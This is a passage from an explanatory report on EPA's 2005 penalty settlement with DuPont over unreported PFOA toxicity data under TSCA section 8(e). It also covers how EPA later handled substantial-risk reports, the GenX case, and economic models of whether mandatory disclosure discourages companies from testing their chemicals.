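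This calculation makes EPA look more timid than it probably was, because it assumes that Judge Gunning would have imposed the maximum penalty. She had to weigh all the statutory factors and could have imposed much less. She might even have decided that the blood results were not reportable, and appeals could have taken years. EPA could also say that $10 million was more than the roughly $7.5 million it would have received, by its own figures, for all four counts if it had won everything except the argument about disruption.

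### The smaller counts

EPA originally alleged that Count 2 ran from July 24, 1991, to March 6, 2001. At the full daily rate, the penalty for that period would have been about $92 million. Because of the dispute over what EPA had waived in 1996, it agreed to count only the years from 1992 to 1996, and it used the lower rate, which reduced the figure to $1,036,433. If DuPont had persuaded the judge to count only the last five years before the complaint, EPA would have recovered nothing on the water claim.

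Count 3 concerned the same sheet of blood results as Count 1, but it treated withholding the sheet as an incomplete answer to a direct request, not as a failure to volunteer evidence. EPA calculated the penalty under a different policy and rated both the potential for harm and the departure from the rules as moderate, because DuPont had sent some information. It set $8,000 for the first day and $1,700 for each of the next 179, a total of $312,300. The violation lasted almost four years, but EPA's calculation stopped at 180 days. The penalty under Count 1 could have been $183.8 million.

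The violation in Count 4 lasted ten days. EPA charged $32,500 for the first day and a thirtieth of that for each of the other nine, for a total of $42,250. DuPont had again failed to report blood results only weeks after EPA accused it of the same thing, but the penalty was small because it depended mainly on the length of the delay, which Bilott's quick action had kept short.

EPA settled Counts 5 to 8 for $250,000 in penalties and $1.25 million in projects. Under its policy, it had calculated a penalty of about $4.5 million for the three rat studies alone. The studies dated from 1997, so they raised the same problem with the five-year limit. EPA also conceded that its guidance on inhalation studies might not have been clear enough, and no judge had ruled on the point.

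### The two projects

The other $6.25 million went to supplemental environmental projects, which EPA (2005) defines as environmentally beneficial projects that a violator undertakes in exchange for a lower penalty. DuPont had to certify that no law already required the projects and that it had not been planning them anyway. Whenever it mentioned the projects in public, it had to say that they arose from an enforcement action.

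The larger project, at $5 million, would study fluorotelomers, a group of related chemicals used in coatings for carpets, clothing and food wrappers. Scientists didn't know how PFOA had entered the blood of people who lived far from any factory, and one possibility was that these coatings broke down into it. Independent laboratories would test nine DuPont products over three years. Some studies would examine whether the products could break down into PFOA, and others would imitate conditions in a wastewater treatment plant. A panel of outside scientists would review the work, and the public could nominate members.

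EPA and DuPont extended the testing project through 2013 to give the laboratory time to develop methods of analysis, but after several attempts it still had trouble characterizing the chemicals. About $3.5 million of the budget had been spent by December 13, 2013, when a new order directed DuPont to spend the remaining $1.5 million on analytical instruments for two universities, for research on fluorinated chemicals in people and the environment. EPA reports no answer to the original question about the nine products in its account of the project.

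The research project may have been a reasonable use of the settlement even though it failed, since EPA could not know in advance that the chemistry would be so difficult. But it was a weak substitute for a penalty, because a fine takes money from the company whatever happens afterward, while the public benefits from research only if it works.

The other project provided $1.25 million for chemistry lessons in Wood County, West Virginia, where Washington Works is located. Eight junior high and high schools (seven in EPA's later description) were to adopt experiments that use safer chemicals or only tiny amounts, to reduce pupils' exposure and hazardous waste. The project had little to do with DuPont's failure to report toxicity data, though the lessons may have been worthwhile.

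### No admission and no criminal charges

The Board approved the settlement on December 21, 2005, a week after receiving it, according to EPA's *E.I. Du Pont de Numours and Company* (2005). DuPont gave up its right to contest the allegations but admitted no liability. It said in the agreement that it was settling to avoid litigation and "unnecessary business disruption." Its general counsel, Stacey Mobley, told ENR, a construction industry magazine, that the company had interpreted the reporting requirements differently from EPA.

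The settlement did not resolve that disagreement. Judge Gunning never ruled on whether the blood results or the water data met the test in section 8(e), or on whether a failure to report under it is a continuing violation. The settlement showed other companies that withholding data could be expensive, without clarifying exactly which data they had to send.

DuPont also faced a criminal inquiry. On May 17, 2005, the Justice Department's environmental crimes section served it with a grand jury subpoena for documents about PFOA. The inquiry ended in October 2007. FloorDaily's *DuPont Won't Face Justice Department Charges* reported that the department had written to DuPont that it would not pursue criminal charges "at this time." In the Associated Press' *DuPont Will Not Face Charges Over Teflon Reporting*, Mobley said the decision supported the company's position that it had "acted responsibly."

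After more than two years with DuPont's documents, the government did not bring a criminal case against the company. That decision does not establish that DuPont committed no crime, since prosecutors have to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt and may drop a case because the evidence is old or the law is unclear.

### Was the penalty large enough?

EPA defended the amount by pointing out that it was the agency's largest administrative penalty under any statute and more than ten times its largest previous penalty under section 8(e). EPA told the Board that the settlement would deter other companies, and it noted that they had been sending in more information since the July 2004 complaint. If the case caused that increase, the charges must have been responsible, since nobody yet knew the size of the penalty.

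Critics compared the penalty with what EPA could have demanded and what DuPont could afford. According to the Los Angeles Times, environmental organizations, particularly the Environmental Working Group, called it a slap on the wrist. Activists had wanted EPA to take at least a year of Teflon profits.

| Comparison | Amount | The $10.25 million penalty as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $313 million | 3.3 percent |
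| One year of Teflon profits | About $200 million | 5.1 percent |
| DuPont's total sales in 2004 | $27 billion | 0.04 percent |
| Settlement with residents, 2004 | Up to $342 million | At least 3 percent |
| Settlement of personal injury claims, 2017 | $670.7 million | 1.5 percent |

The newspaper did not explain how it calculated $313 million, but applying the full daily rates to the first three counts gives almost exactly that total: about $184 million for the blood results, $92 million for the water and $38 million for the incomplete answer. The maximum is a poor standard for judging the settlement because it assumes that EPA would have won every disputed point and counts the same blood results twice, under two laws.

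When EPA sets a penalty, it normally tries to recover whatever the company gained by breaking the law. It added nothing for this in DuPont's case because the gain, as EPA calculates it for failures to report, was much smaller than the penalty. That calculation presumably covers only the few days' work a company saves by not preparing a report, so it would leave out what DuPont earned from Teflon during the two decades when EPA lacked the data.

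Nobody knows how much of those earnings depended on DuPont's failure to report. EWG's claim that prompt reporting in 1981 could have dramatically changed the profitability of Teflon seems overstated, given how rarely EPA managed to restrict any existing chemical. But even a small risk to the business could outweigh the fine. At $200 million a year, a one-in-ten chance of losing a single year's profits would cost DuPont $20 million on average, more than the penalty and the projects together. A company that reasoned this way and expected a fair chance of never being caught would have had little financial reason to report.

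The lawsuits cost DuPont far more than EPA's penalty did. In July 2004, two weeks after EPA's first complaint, DuPont announced it had set aside $45 million for the residents' class action. That August, The New York Times quoted an analyst who expected the EPA case to have no immediate effect on the company. The class action and the later injury claims, which DuPont shared with Chemours, came to as much as $1 billion, almost a hundred times the penalty.

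Those payments were meant to compensate residents for contaminated water and, later, for illness, while EPA penalized DuPont for not sending the agency information. If DuPont had reported everything in 1981 and gone on releasing PFOA, it would have owed EPA nothing under section 8(e), but its neighbors could still have sued.

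## Are substantial-risk reports filed, read and acted on today?

Companies now send EPA about 550 substantial-risk reports a year, more than they did around the time of the DuPont settlement. But EPA almost stopped publishing the reports from 2019 to early 2022, and by 2025 more than 3,000 were waiting for agency review. Some reports have helped get dangerous chemicals off the market, but EPA took more than fifteen years to publish an assessment based on DuPont's reports about GenX, the chemical the company introduced to replace PFOA.

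### How many reports companies file

A federal law limiting government paperwork requires EPA to ask the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) every few years for permission to keep collecting the reports. These requests contain the best public counts. According to EPA's 2026 request, *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*, companies had filed 25,222 initial reports by mid-December 2025. The 2009 version shows that about 10,500 of them followed the 1991 audit program. That amnesty therefore accounts for more than 40 percent of the reports EPA has received in 49 years.

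The table combines the counts in those two requests with the ones EPA submitted around 2014. The first row is a yearly average, calculated by subtracting the audit reports from the 16,063 filed by June 2005 and dividing the rest by 28.5 years.

| Period | Initial reports per year |
|---|---|
| January 1977 to June 2005, without the audit program | 195 on average |
| Fiscal year 2006 | 418 |
| Fiscal year 2007 | 379 |
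| Fiscal year 2008 | 373 |
| Fiscal year 2011 | 341 |
| Fiscal year 2012 | 385 |
| Fiscal year 2013 | 271 |
| 2022 to 2024 | 552 on average, possibly including follow-ups |

In December 2005 EPA told the Environmental Appeals Board that companies had been sending in more information since its July 2004 complaint against DuPont. Consistent with that, companies filed twice as many reports a year in fiscal 2006 to 2008 as they had on average over the earlier 28 years. But filing may have been rising well before the complaint, and EPA's requests don't give the yearly counts from before 2004 that would show whether it was.

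In 2009, EPA attributed the increase partly to publicity about enforcement and partly to programs that made information about chemicals public, such as the High Production Volume Challenge. In that program, EPA asked manufacturers for basic test data on chemicals produced at a million pounds a year or more. Reports could therefore have increased because of findings from new tests, even if no company had become more afraid of EPA.

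The size of the increase is also uncertain. EPA described it in hours of paperwork, which it estimated had risen by 12,380 a year to 30,515. Some of that rise may come from EPA's higher estimate of the time needed for each initial report, which went from 27 hours in 2003 to 51 hours in 2009.

The number of substantial-risk reports fell by about a third between fiscal 2006 and fiscal 2013. If the DuPont case did frighten companies into reporting, that effect seems to have faded, though the end of a wave of testing could also explain the decline.

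The later rise to 552 is probably real, but EPA has not explained it. EPA's running total grew by 5,972 initial reports between November 2013 and December 2025, or nearly 500 a year, compared with an average of 332 a year in fiscal 2011 to 2013. The 552 alone does not establish an increase, because EPA used to count follow-up reports separately and did not do so in 2026. Companies also filed an average of 270 follow-ups a year in fiscal 2011 to 2013, for a total of 602 reports a year, so they might be filing less now if the 552 includes follow-ups.

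Only about 35 companies file these reports in a typical year, with an average of 16 reports each. The number of submitters, including voluntary ones, fell from about 71 a year in 2011–2013 to 37 a year in 2022–2024. EPA says nearly all reports come from large and medium-sized companies, mainly because they can afford toxicity tests.

Filing costs little for companies of that size. EPA now estimates that a report takes about 50 hours, mostly for managers to evaluate the data, and costs about $5,100. All the companies together spend $2.8 million a year on section 8(e), roughly a quarter of what DuPont paid in penalties in 2005.

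### Enforcement after the DuPont settlement

3M, which had supplied DuPont with PFOA, agreed in 2006 to pay $1,521,481 for 244 counts under TSCA. According to EPA, the company disclosed all of them itself after reviewing 28 business units and facilities under an audit agreement. The counts included late substantial-risk reports and failures to notify EPA about new chemicals. 3M neither admitted nor denied breaking the law, and EPA made its own determination in only ten instances. EPA said the audit had produced valuable information that 3M had not previously reported.

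The penalty works out to about $6,200 per count, close to the $6,000 that EPA charged for an ordinary study in the 1991 program. EPA again offered modest penalties to companies that searched their own files, and the search again turned up findings that companies should have reported earlier.

DuPont faced a second penalty case four years later. The docket, EPA's *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company* (2010), records a consent agreement on December 8, 2010, and a final order a week later. One attachment lists studies DuPont designated as section 8(e) reports, and another lists studies it designated "For Your Information." EPA created the second label for voluntary submissions, and it lets a company submit a study without conceding that it was required to. EPA's *Reporting a TSCA Chemical Substantial Risk Notice* explains that manufacturers sometimes use the label when they are unsure whether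 a finding supports a conclusion of substantial risk.

Companies rarely take that option. EPA received an average of five "For Your Information" submissions a year from 2022 to 2024, and some came from people with no duty to report. Companies that are uncertain seem to file either a formal report or nothing.

The Pump Handle (2007), a public health blog, complained that the provision behind DuPont's record penalty in the 2005 settlement lacked the staff and vigorous enforcement one would expect, at least against companies other than DuPont. The later cases provide little evidence against this. 3M had volunteered its violations, the 2010 case was against DuPont again, and EPA lost the Elementis case on appeal in 2015. The maximum penalty is now about $50,000 a day, twice what it was in 1991, but this does little to deter a company that doesn't expect EPA to look for violations.

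### What EPA does with a report

When a company files electronically, as almost all now do, the report goes straight into the Chemical Information System, EPA's internal archive. EPA (2022) describes what should happen next. Staff enter the main facts, including the effect, dose, species and length of exposure, into another internal database. If the report contains enough detail, a contractor may summarize it for use in risk assessments. Some of the data also go into computer models that predict how toxic an untested chemical will be.

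EPA also does what it calls a screening-level evaluation to decide whether a report deserves more attention and who should see it. This evaluation considers only the data in the report, not how many people are exposed to the chemical or what else EPA knows about its toxicity.

DuPont also seems to have judged its PFOA findings one at a time. This approach makes more sense as a first sort, because EPA's risk assessors are supposed to combine the evidence later. But they do so only for the chemicals they are assessing, so four weak warnings about any other chemical could arrive over ten years without anyone considering them together.

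EPA budgets 7.1 hours of staff time for each electronic report, about a seventh of the time the company spends on it. For all reports, that totals 3,963 hours a year, the work of about two full-time employees, and costs just under $500,000.

*EPA Withheld Reports of Substantial Risk Posed by 1,240 Chemicals* (The Intercept, 2021) draws on interviews with two EPA scientists who asked to stay anonymous because they feared retaliation. One said that substantial-risk reports were going into a "black hole" and that nobody evaluated them or checked whether they changed EPA's understanding of a chemical. EPA denied this and said that its staff reviewed every report promptly.

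The scientists also said the archive was hard to search and the reports were missing from the databases assessors used most. One thought it very likely that EPA should have reached different conclusions about some chemicals. EPA replied that assessors routinely used the reports, but admitted the archive could be "cumbersome," especially for less experienced staff. The scientists did not identify an assessment that had reached the wrong conclusion, so their account is better evidence that the process was broken than that it caused harm.

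Four years later, EPA partly confirmed what they had said. In October 2025, it announced that it had cleared a backlog of more than 3,000 reports that needed review and routing, and that the backlog had been growing for four years (EPA 2025). At the recent rate, companies file about 2,200 initial reports in four years, plus some follow-ups, so the backlog probably contained most of the reports companies had sent in that time.

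In the announcement, EPA credited the Trump administration with clearing the backlog. The four years it mentioned fell mostly under President Biden, so the agency's new leaders had a reason to make the problem look large. But the whistleblowers had described much the same problem in 2021, which makes the backlog easier to believe.

In the 2026 request, EPA states that it reviews all reports "shortly after receipt." This is harder to believe because EPA used the same words in 2009 and around 2014, and seems to have copied them without checking whether they were still true.

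A special team at EPA went through the backlog of 3,000 reports, flagged 920 of them, almost a third, as high interest, and sent those to staff around the agency. Some of the flagged reports may have been waiting for years. At 7.1 hours each, the full backlog would have taken one person about ten years to review. The team may have been large, but it probably gave most reports a much quicker look, just enough to decide who should see them.

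### Three years without publication

EPA publishes substantial-risk reports in ChemView, a searchable public database. It posted 481 in 2017 and 569 in 2018. According to The Intercept, it posted only one between January 2019 and the end of October 2021, although companies sent at least 1,240 during that time. The unpublished reports described cancer, damage to the brain and nervous system, and harm to honeybees. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Stops Posting 'Critically Important' Chemical Risk Data* (2021) reported that two had been posted by December, and that businesses as well as public interest groups had relied on the data.

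EPA acknowledged the lapse. It blamed a shortage of money, both in its reply to The Intercept and in Inside EPA's *EPA Says Budget Gap Halted Releases Of TSCA ‘Substantial Risk’ Reports* (2021). The following February, it said that the one employee who prepared the reports for publication, largely by hand, had retired in December 2018. It said the colleagues who might have taken over were busy with documents about new chemicals, because EPA's previous administrator had promised a senator to make the new chemicals program more transparent.

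The whistleblowers said that EPA had moved some of the staff to an online tool, known inside the agency as the "pizza tracker," that lets companies follow their applications to sell new chemicals. EPA denied shifting money specifically from one task to the other, but agreed that it had given the tracking work priority.

The retirement adequately explains when EPA stopped publishing. Eve Gartner, a lawyer at the environmental organization Earthjustice, suspected that the chemical industry had lobbied the agency to stop. That is possible, but the lapse continued for a year under an administration that had no obvious wish to help the industry in this way. E&E News' *EPA’s failure to disclose chemical health risks draws ire* describes a severe staff shortage in the chemicals office that was also delaying its risk assessments.

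The word "withheld" in The Intercept's headline is a little strong. TSCA does not require EPA to publish the reports, and throughout the lapse anyone could request copies by email or read them at the agency's offices in Washington. But this access was not much help to someone who didn't know a report existed.

In January 2022 Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), which represents government whistleblowers, sued for the reports under the Freedom of Information Act. EPA began publishing reports again on January 25. PEER credited the lawsuit, while EPA called the change the first phase of a plan to automate the work. Both explanations could be true, but the lawsuit probably mattered more, because EPA acted within weeks of it after three years of inactivity.

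By November 2022, EPA had published more than 3,300 notices received between January 2019 and December 2021 (EPA, 2022), far more than the 1,240 the whistleblowers had counted. The two figures probably measure different things, because EPA counted "records," which may include follow-ups and separate documents from the same company. EPA also promised to try to publish complete new reports within a week, and by 2025 its system was uploading non-confidential ones automatically.

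### Reports without a name

Even a published report may not name the chemical it is about. For decades companies could mark most of a report as confidential business information, and EPA would release a "sanitized" copy with those parts removed. *Shining a (partly shaded) light on nanomaterials that present "substantial risk"* (2008), a blog post from the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy organization, found that these copies often omitted the name of the substance, the company, or both.

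When a manufacturer removes a chemical's name from a report, people cannot find the report by searching for that name. For example, a water utility checking whether an unfamiliar chemical in its river is dangerous could miss a report from years earlier that the chemical causes tumors in rats. DuPont also removed the names of the three chemicals in its rat inhalation studies.

Companies have a legitimate interest in keeping chemical names secret, because a new molecule may be the product of years of research and a competitor could learn from its exact name what to copy. When EPA announced in 2010 that it would review confidentiality claims and publish the names if it found the claims unjustified, the chemical industry objected that this would violate its intellectual property rights.

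Congress rewrote TSCA's confidentiality rules in 2016, and EPA's *Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) New and Existing Chemicals Inspection Manual* (2022) describes how they now work. A company must justify most confidentiality claims when it makes them, and an official must certify that the justification is true. The law gives little confidentiality protection to health and safety studies once the company has offered the chemical for sale. Under certain conditions, EPA can also show confidential information to state, tribal and local governments, health and environmental professionals, and emergency responders. Before the amendments, Auer and colleagues note, even state officials could not see this information.

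The confidentiality rules are looser for chemicals that are not yet on the market. A company that claimed a new chemical's identity as confidential when it first notified EPA generally does not have to justify that claim until it offers the chemical for sale. EPA says that substantial-risk reports are often about chemicals that have not reached commercial production, so this exception may cover many of them. The secrecy is easier to defend because the public is not yet exposed to these chemicals, but workers in the laboratory or pilot plant may be.

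### Reports that led to action

The best-documented success involved PFOS, a chemical related to PFOA that came to EPA's attention through substantial-risk reports in the late 1990s. New studies showed that PFOS had unusual and serious effects in animals, lasted a very long time in the environment, and was present in people and wildlife around the world. After discussions with EPA, 3M voluntarily stopped making it. EPA then used TSCA's provision on significant new uses to strictly limit the use of about 270 related chemicals, so that another company could not take over the business.

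Auer and colleagues, who give this account, helped run EPA's chemicals program and have some reason to present it as a success. But the sequence of events is clear, and it began with the reports. It also shows how EPA, which could rarely force an existing chemical off the market, could instead persuade a manufacturer to withdraw and then stop other companies from taking its place. Damaging evidence from the manufacturer's own files made it easier to persuade.

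In 2006 EPA took a similar approach to PFOA, asking the major companies to cut their global emissions of PFOA and similar chemicals by 95 percent by 2010 and to work toward eliminating them by 2015. By early 2016 the companies were on track, according to Auer and colleagues. EPA had by then received much of its information about PFOA from Bilott's lawsuit and its own investigation, so section 8(e) deserves less of the credit here.

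Most reports are used less visibly, as evidence about similar new chemicals. When a new chemical arrives without test data, EPA has to guess its effects from those of chemicals with a similar structure. If a company proposes a new solvent, for example, and an old report describes nerve damage in rats from a similar chemical, EPA can ask for tests or limit how the solvent is used. EPA says that it routinely uses the reports this way, and that the reports have also informed orders for testing existing chemicals and advisories about controlling exposure.

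Companies may also act on a finding before EPA does. Many have told EPA that, in response to the data they were reporting, they warned workers and customers, changed labels, altered how they made or handled the chemical, or stopped production. Preparing a report forces managers to decide whether a result is serious, which may well prompt some of these changes. But the companies already had the results, and a responsible company might have taken the same steps without section 8(e). EPA's requests contain no figures for how often companies took them.

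In 2010 OMB asked EPA to reconsider whether it was useful to collect preliminary laboratory results that could not justify regulatory action. EPA conceded that one study is rarely enough for regulation, but answered that early results can alert it to problems while it is reviewing a chemical and cause it to delay a decision. This is a fair defense of collecting early results, but it depends on someone noticing them.

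### GenX and the reports that nobody used

DuPont sent EPA 16 substantial-risk reports about GenX between 2006 and 2013. In laboratory tests, the new chemical caused many of the same problems as PFOA, including cancer and reproductive harm. DuPont filed the first report soon after the 2005 settlement, and it did not take a lawsuit to bring out the evidence, as it had with PFOA.

The reports were available in ChemView when The Intercept wrote about them in 2016, but EPA had not announced them and, according to The Intercept, seemed not to know it had them. An EPA employee told the reporter that "a lot of them do just get filed away." This may be a little unfair to the agency as a whole. Auer and colleagues write that EPA had used its powers over new chemicals to oversee more than 150 alternatives to PFOA and its relatives, so people in that program had presumably looked at chemicals like GenX.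 But their work did not keep GenX out of the drinking water of more than a million people in North Carolina.

On October 25, 2021, EPA published toxicity assessments of two closely related GenX chemicals and found both very toxic. It relied largely on the reports DuPont had submitted years earlier. It also used a report sent that March by Chemours, DuPont's former fluorochemicals business. Chemours reported that about 80 percent of blood samples from workers at a plant outside the United States contained one of the two chemicals.

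EPA used the Chemours report within seven months, while the first DuPont report went unused for fifteen years. In 2021 EPA already had people assessing GenX who would have wanted any new data about it, but it apparently had no one assessing it in 2006.

The GenX case also casts some doubt on EPA's argument that it could have dealt with PFOA sooner if it had received the human blood results in 1981. EPA received the GenX evidence promptly and still took more than fifteen years to publish an assessment. It might have moved faster on PFOA, especially since that evidence came from people and not only from animals, but the GenX case suggests that DuPont's silence was only one of the obstacles to EPA action.

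The Intercept found a larger group of possible failures in 2019, when it searched ChemView and identified 40 other new PFAS with substantial-risk reports. Animals given these chemicals had developed convulsions, bleeding in the lungs, abnormal skulls, and cancers of the kidney, pancreas and testicles. As of late 2021, all 40 were allowed on the market and none was regulated.

That does not prove that EPA should have banned 40 chemicals. Companies must report serious effects in animals even if they occur only at doses far above anything people encounter, so EPA will sometimes be right to take no action after reading a report. But that decision should leave some record, such as a note explaining why the exposure was too low to matter. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether EPA judged the chemical harmless or forgot about the report.

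### Changes in 2025 and 2026

EPA has started to address the problem that GenX revealed. Since clearing the backlog, it has sorted incoming reports into more detailed categories. It also now sends staff automatic weekly emails about new reports that may be relevant to their work, so a scientist assessing a chemical no longer has to think of searching the archive. About 65 people across the agency receive these emails, on subjects such as PFAS, pesticides and new chemicals.

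The emails are less useful when nobody is assessing the chemical. A report on an obscure substance may match a category and reach an inbox, but somebody still has to decide that it matters and find time to pursue it. The 2026 request budgets 7.1 hours per report, which does not leave much time for that.

EPA is also rewriting its guidance, which it has not updated in more than 20 years, and plans to publish a draft for comment in 2026. Companies had complained that the old documents were confusing. EPA says the new version will cover results from methods that do not use live animals, which toxicologists rely on much more now than in 2003, and explain what levels of hazard and exposure make ordinary contamination reportable. EPA suspended its first guidance on contamination 35 years ago, and 3M, one of the companies that knows the subject best, still finds the replacement unclear.

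In 2025 the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade group, asked EPA to use substantial-risk reports to evaluate the restrictions it places on new chemicals. When EPA reviews a new chemical, it often predicts the toxicity from the chemical's structure. If the company later tests the chemical and reports a serious effect, EPA can check whether it had predicted that effect and whether the restrictions were strict enough. The reports could also show where EPA had been too cautious, though less reliably, because companies do not have to report reassuring results. EPA said it had done this kind of analysis before and planned to continue in the near future.

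### The reports that companies do not file

No one can tell from the number of reports EPA receives how many it should have received. In a year with few reports, companies may have found few dangers, run few tests, or withheld more results. The recent increase also has more than one possible explanation.

In 2009, EPA assumed that for every two reports companies filed, they examined one more set of data and decided they did not have to report it, which would have been about 195 such decisions a year. EPA used this figure only to estimate paperwork, gave no evidence for it, and dropped it from the next request to avoid inflating the total. The estimate does not measure how many of those decisions were wrong. If one in ten was wrong, EPA would have missed about 20 reportable findings a year, but the true share could be close to zero or well over half.

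Only about 35 companies a year report a substantial risk, although EPA regularly collects production data on about 7,000 of the chemicals that companies make in the largest volumes. This is further but weak evidence that some reports go unfiled, because the other companies may have nothing to report. Many of the smaller ones have probably never paid for a toxicity test.

Better evidence comes from the 1991 program and 3M's later audit, in which companies searched their own files and found information that EPA had not received. But these companies had volunteered, and they chose what to hand over, so we can't use their results to estimate how much unreported information other companies hold. To find out, EPA would have to pick companies at random, including some that had never filed a report, and have its own toxicologists read their studies.

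## Can a duty to report bad findings discourage companies from testing?

A company can avoid most of its reporting obligations under section 8(e) by not testing its chemicals. The duty covers only information that a company obtains, and EPA says companies don't have to seek it out. A manufacturer that pays for a cancer study may have to report tumors, while a competitor that runs no study has nothing to report. If enough companies avoid testing for this reason, EPA could end up knowing less than if the duty did not exist.

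### What the economic models predict

Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, mostly with sellers and customers rather than companies and regulators. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) reached a result they call paradoxical, that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. Their model assumes that testing costs nothing, so the result depends on how customers interpret a seller's silence. If sellers may hide their results, customers suspect that a silent seller tested its product and got a bad result, so a seller with a decent product tests it to remove that suspicion. If sellers must publish every result, customers infer only that a silent seller never tested, which they hold against it less.

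However, less testing is not always a loss. Shavell (1994) concluded in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* that sellers who may keep quiet have too much incentive to investigate. A seller might pay for a test just to get a higher price when the news is good, even if nobody can use the information. Shavell therefore favored mandatory disclosure for sellers. He thought buyers might need the freedom to stay silent, since an oil company would have little reason to survey a farm before buying it if it had to tell the farmer about any oil it found.

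Polinsky and Shavell (2010) model both effects together in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. In their model, each firm makes a different product and does not know how harmful it is, but can pay to find out. Customers know how harmful products are on average, but not whether a particular firm has tested.

Suppose that half of all products are harmless and half are dangerous. A firm earns $25,000 if customers know its product is harmless, $4,000 if they know it is dangerous, and $12,250 if they know the firm has not found out which it is. These profits fit a straight-line demand curve. If firms must disclose their results, a firm that tests earns $14,500 on average, so the test is worth $2,250 to it. In general, if π(h) is the profit of a firm whose customers expect harm h, a test is worth E[π(h)] − π(E[h]), the average profit when customers know the harm minus the profit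 when they expect the average harm.

If firms may stay silent, the same test is worth more. Suppose that half of the firms test. A third of the silent firms are then hiding bad results, so customers become warier of all silent firms, and each earns only $9,000. A firm that tests earns $25,000 after a good result and $9,000 after a bad one that it hides, or $17,000 on average. The test is now worth $8,000. Its value is higher both because the firm can hide a bad result and because customers are more suspicious of untested products.

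Firms whose tests cost between $2,250 and $8,000 would therefore test only if they could hide the results. The information is worth $4,500 to society if customers make the best use of it, so only the tests that cost less than that would be worth doing. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better overall, and they could not find a simple condition for when each one is.

Their answer also depends on who pays for the harm. If firms are liable only for carelessness, careful firms pay nothing and the results stay the same. If firms must compensate everyone they harm, customers stop caring about the risk, so requiring firms to disclose it makes no difference.

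### Customers and neighbors

These models fit a product that endangers its buyers, such as a faulty ladder, better than a chemical that pollutes a river. People in Lubeck were exposed to PFOA through their drinking water, not as buyers of Teflon. Most people buying a nonstick pan had no reason to ask about tap water in West Virginia, so evidence that the water was safe would have sold few extra pans. When the harm falls on people other than its customers, a company has less to gain from a good result and may not test even if it is free to hide whatever it finds.

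The case for voluntary disclosure is also weaker when a regulator wants warnings. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the one advantage of letting companies stay silent is that they test more and share more good news with customers, while the additional bad results stay hidden. Abolishing the reporting duty might lead companies to run more tests, but the regulator would have no reason to expect more warnings.

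The hidden tests could still do some good if the companies acted on them privately. Polinsky and Shavell leave out this possibility and assume that firms obey a duty to disclose. DuPont's case suggests that both the omission and the assumption matter.

### A worked example

Suppose a company is deciding whether to test a chemical it already sells. The test costs $300,000 and has a 20 percent chance of revealing a serious hazard. Reporting the hazard would cost the company $10 million in lost sales and new safety measures. If it conceals the hazard, it has a 10 percent chance of being caught and penalized. Either way, knowing about the hazard lets it improve its ventilation or capture its emissions, which saves $4 million in later claims from workers and neighbors.

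Start with a penalty of $10 million, about what DuPont paid. The average cost of concealment is then $1 million, because the company is caught one time in ten. Compared with not testing, the company gains or loses the following amounts on average:

- Testing and reporting: 20 percent of ($4 million − $10 million), minus $300,000, a loss of $1.5 million.
- Testing and concealing: 20 percent of ($4 million − $1 million), minus $300,000, a gain of $300,000.

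The company tests and conceals what it finds. A second company is identical except that knowing about the hazard would save it $12 million in claims, perhaps because more people live near its plant.

| Penalty for concealment | Company that saves $4 million by knowing | Company that saves $12 million by knowing |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Tests and conceals (gains $0.3 million) | Tests and conceals (gains $1.9 million) |
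| $50 million | Does not test | Tests and conceals (gains $1.1 million) |
| $150 million | Does not test | Tests and reports (gains $0.1 million) |

Both companies would rather report than conceal once the penalty exceeds $100 million, because a one-in-ten chance of paying it then costs more on average than the $10 million they lose by reporting. But the first company stops testing once the penalty reaches $25 million, so a penalty high enough to make the second company report leaves the first with no test results to report.

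Raising the penalty from $10 million to $50 million does harm in the first case. EPA learns nothing at either level, but at $10 million the company at least knows about the hazard and quietly fixes its ventilation. A moderate penalty can therefore be worse than a small one, unless something else makes the company test.

This example assumes that a good result has no value, which is too pessimistic for many products. If customers ask for safety data and a clean result is worth $2 million to the first company, the expected value of testing rises by $1.6 million. With a $150 million penalty, the company would then test and report.

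In the same example, if the first company thinks the chance of a bad result is 50 percent instead of 20, testing and reporting costs it $3.3 million on average instead of $1.5 million. The company therefore saves more by not testing when it has more reason to suspect a hazard.

Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, find a similar problem when a homeowner suspects water under the foundations. Shavell had assumed that buyer and seller start with the same knowledge. If the seller knows more, a duty to disclose can lead owners of sound houses to pay for surveys they do not need, just to set themselves apart. Owners of doubtful houses, meanwhile, avoid surveys that would allow someone to repair the damage. For chemicals, this suggests that companies may skimp more on follow-up studies after a worrying result than on routine tests. DuPont's 1981 pregnancy survey, which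 it could have extended to more workers, may be an example.

### Are bigger penalties and more inspections the same?

In the worked example, doubling EPA's penalty has the same effect as doubling its chance of catching the company. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2017) shows why this may not hold when customers are watching. In its model, a firm decides whether to pay for a test, which may come back good, bad or inconclusive. If the firm publishes nothing, an inspector looks for defects and fines the firm if the inspection shows it hid one.

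The better an inspector is, the more it reassures customers when the inspector finds nothing. An untested product that passes inspection can then sell nearly as well as a tested one, so the firm has less reason to test. A larger fine does not have this effect on an honest firm, which never expects to pay it. Dahm and colleagues find that more inspection can reduce welfare even if it costs nothing, and that the best fine may be below the maximum if society gets some value from the good results that a selective firm publishes.

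*Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye 2017) shows that penalties can even make sellers disclose less often. In its model, a seller who hid an estimate of an asset's value must pay damages to the buyer, and raising the damages or the chance of being caught can reduce disclosure. One plausible reason is that buyers will pay more to a silent seller if they expect compensation later. This reason would not apply to section 8(e), since penalties go to the government, not to the neighbors.

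These papers show under what assumptions a reporting duty can discourage testing, but none of them measures how companies behave. The size of the effect depends on numbers that nobody has for chemicals, most importantly the chance of being caught withholding bad findings.

### How much testing had companies done?

*Commons Ignorance* (Wagner 2004) is the best-known legal argument that American environmental law rewards companies for not knowing what harm they cause. Private research flourishes in medicine and computing because it leads to profitable products. But a company that documents the harm it causes, for example by studying its factory's effect on a river, is more likely to face fines and new restrictions than to be rewarded. Wagner argues that lawmakers wrongly assumed that evidence of harm would turn up and that companies would accept it without a fight.

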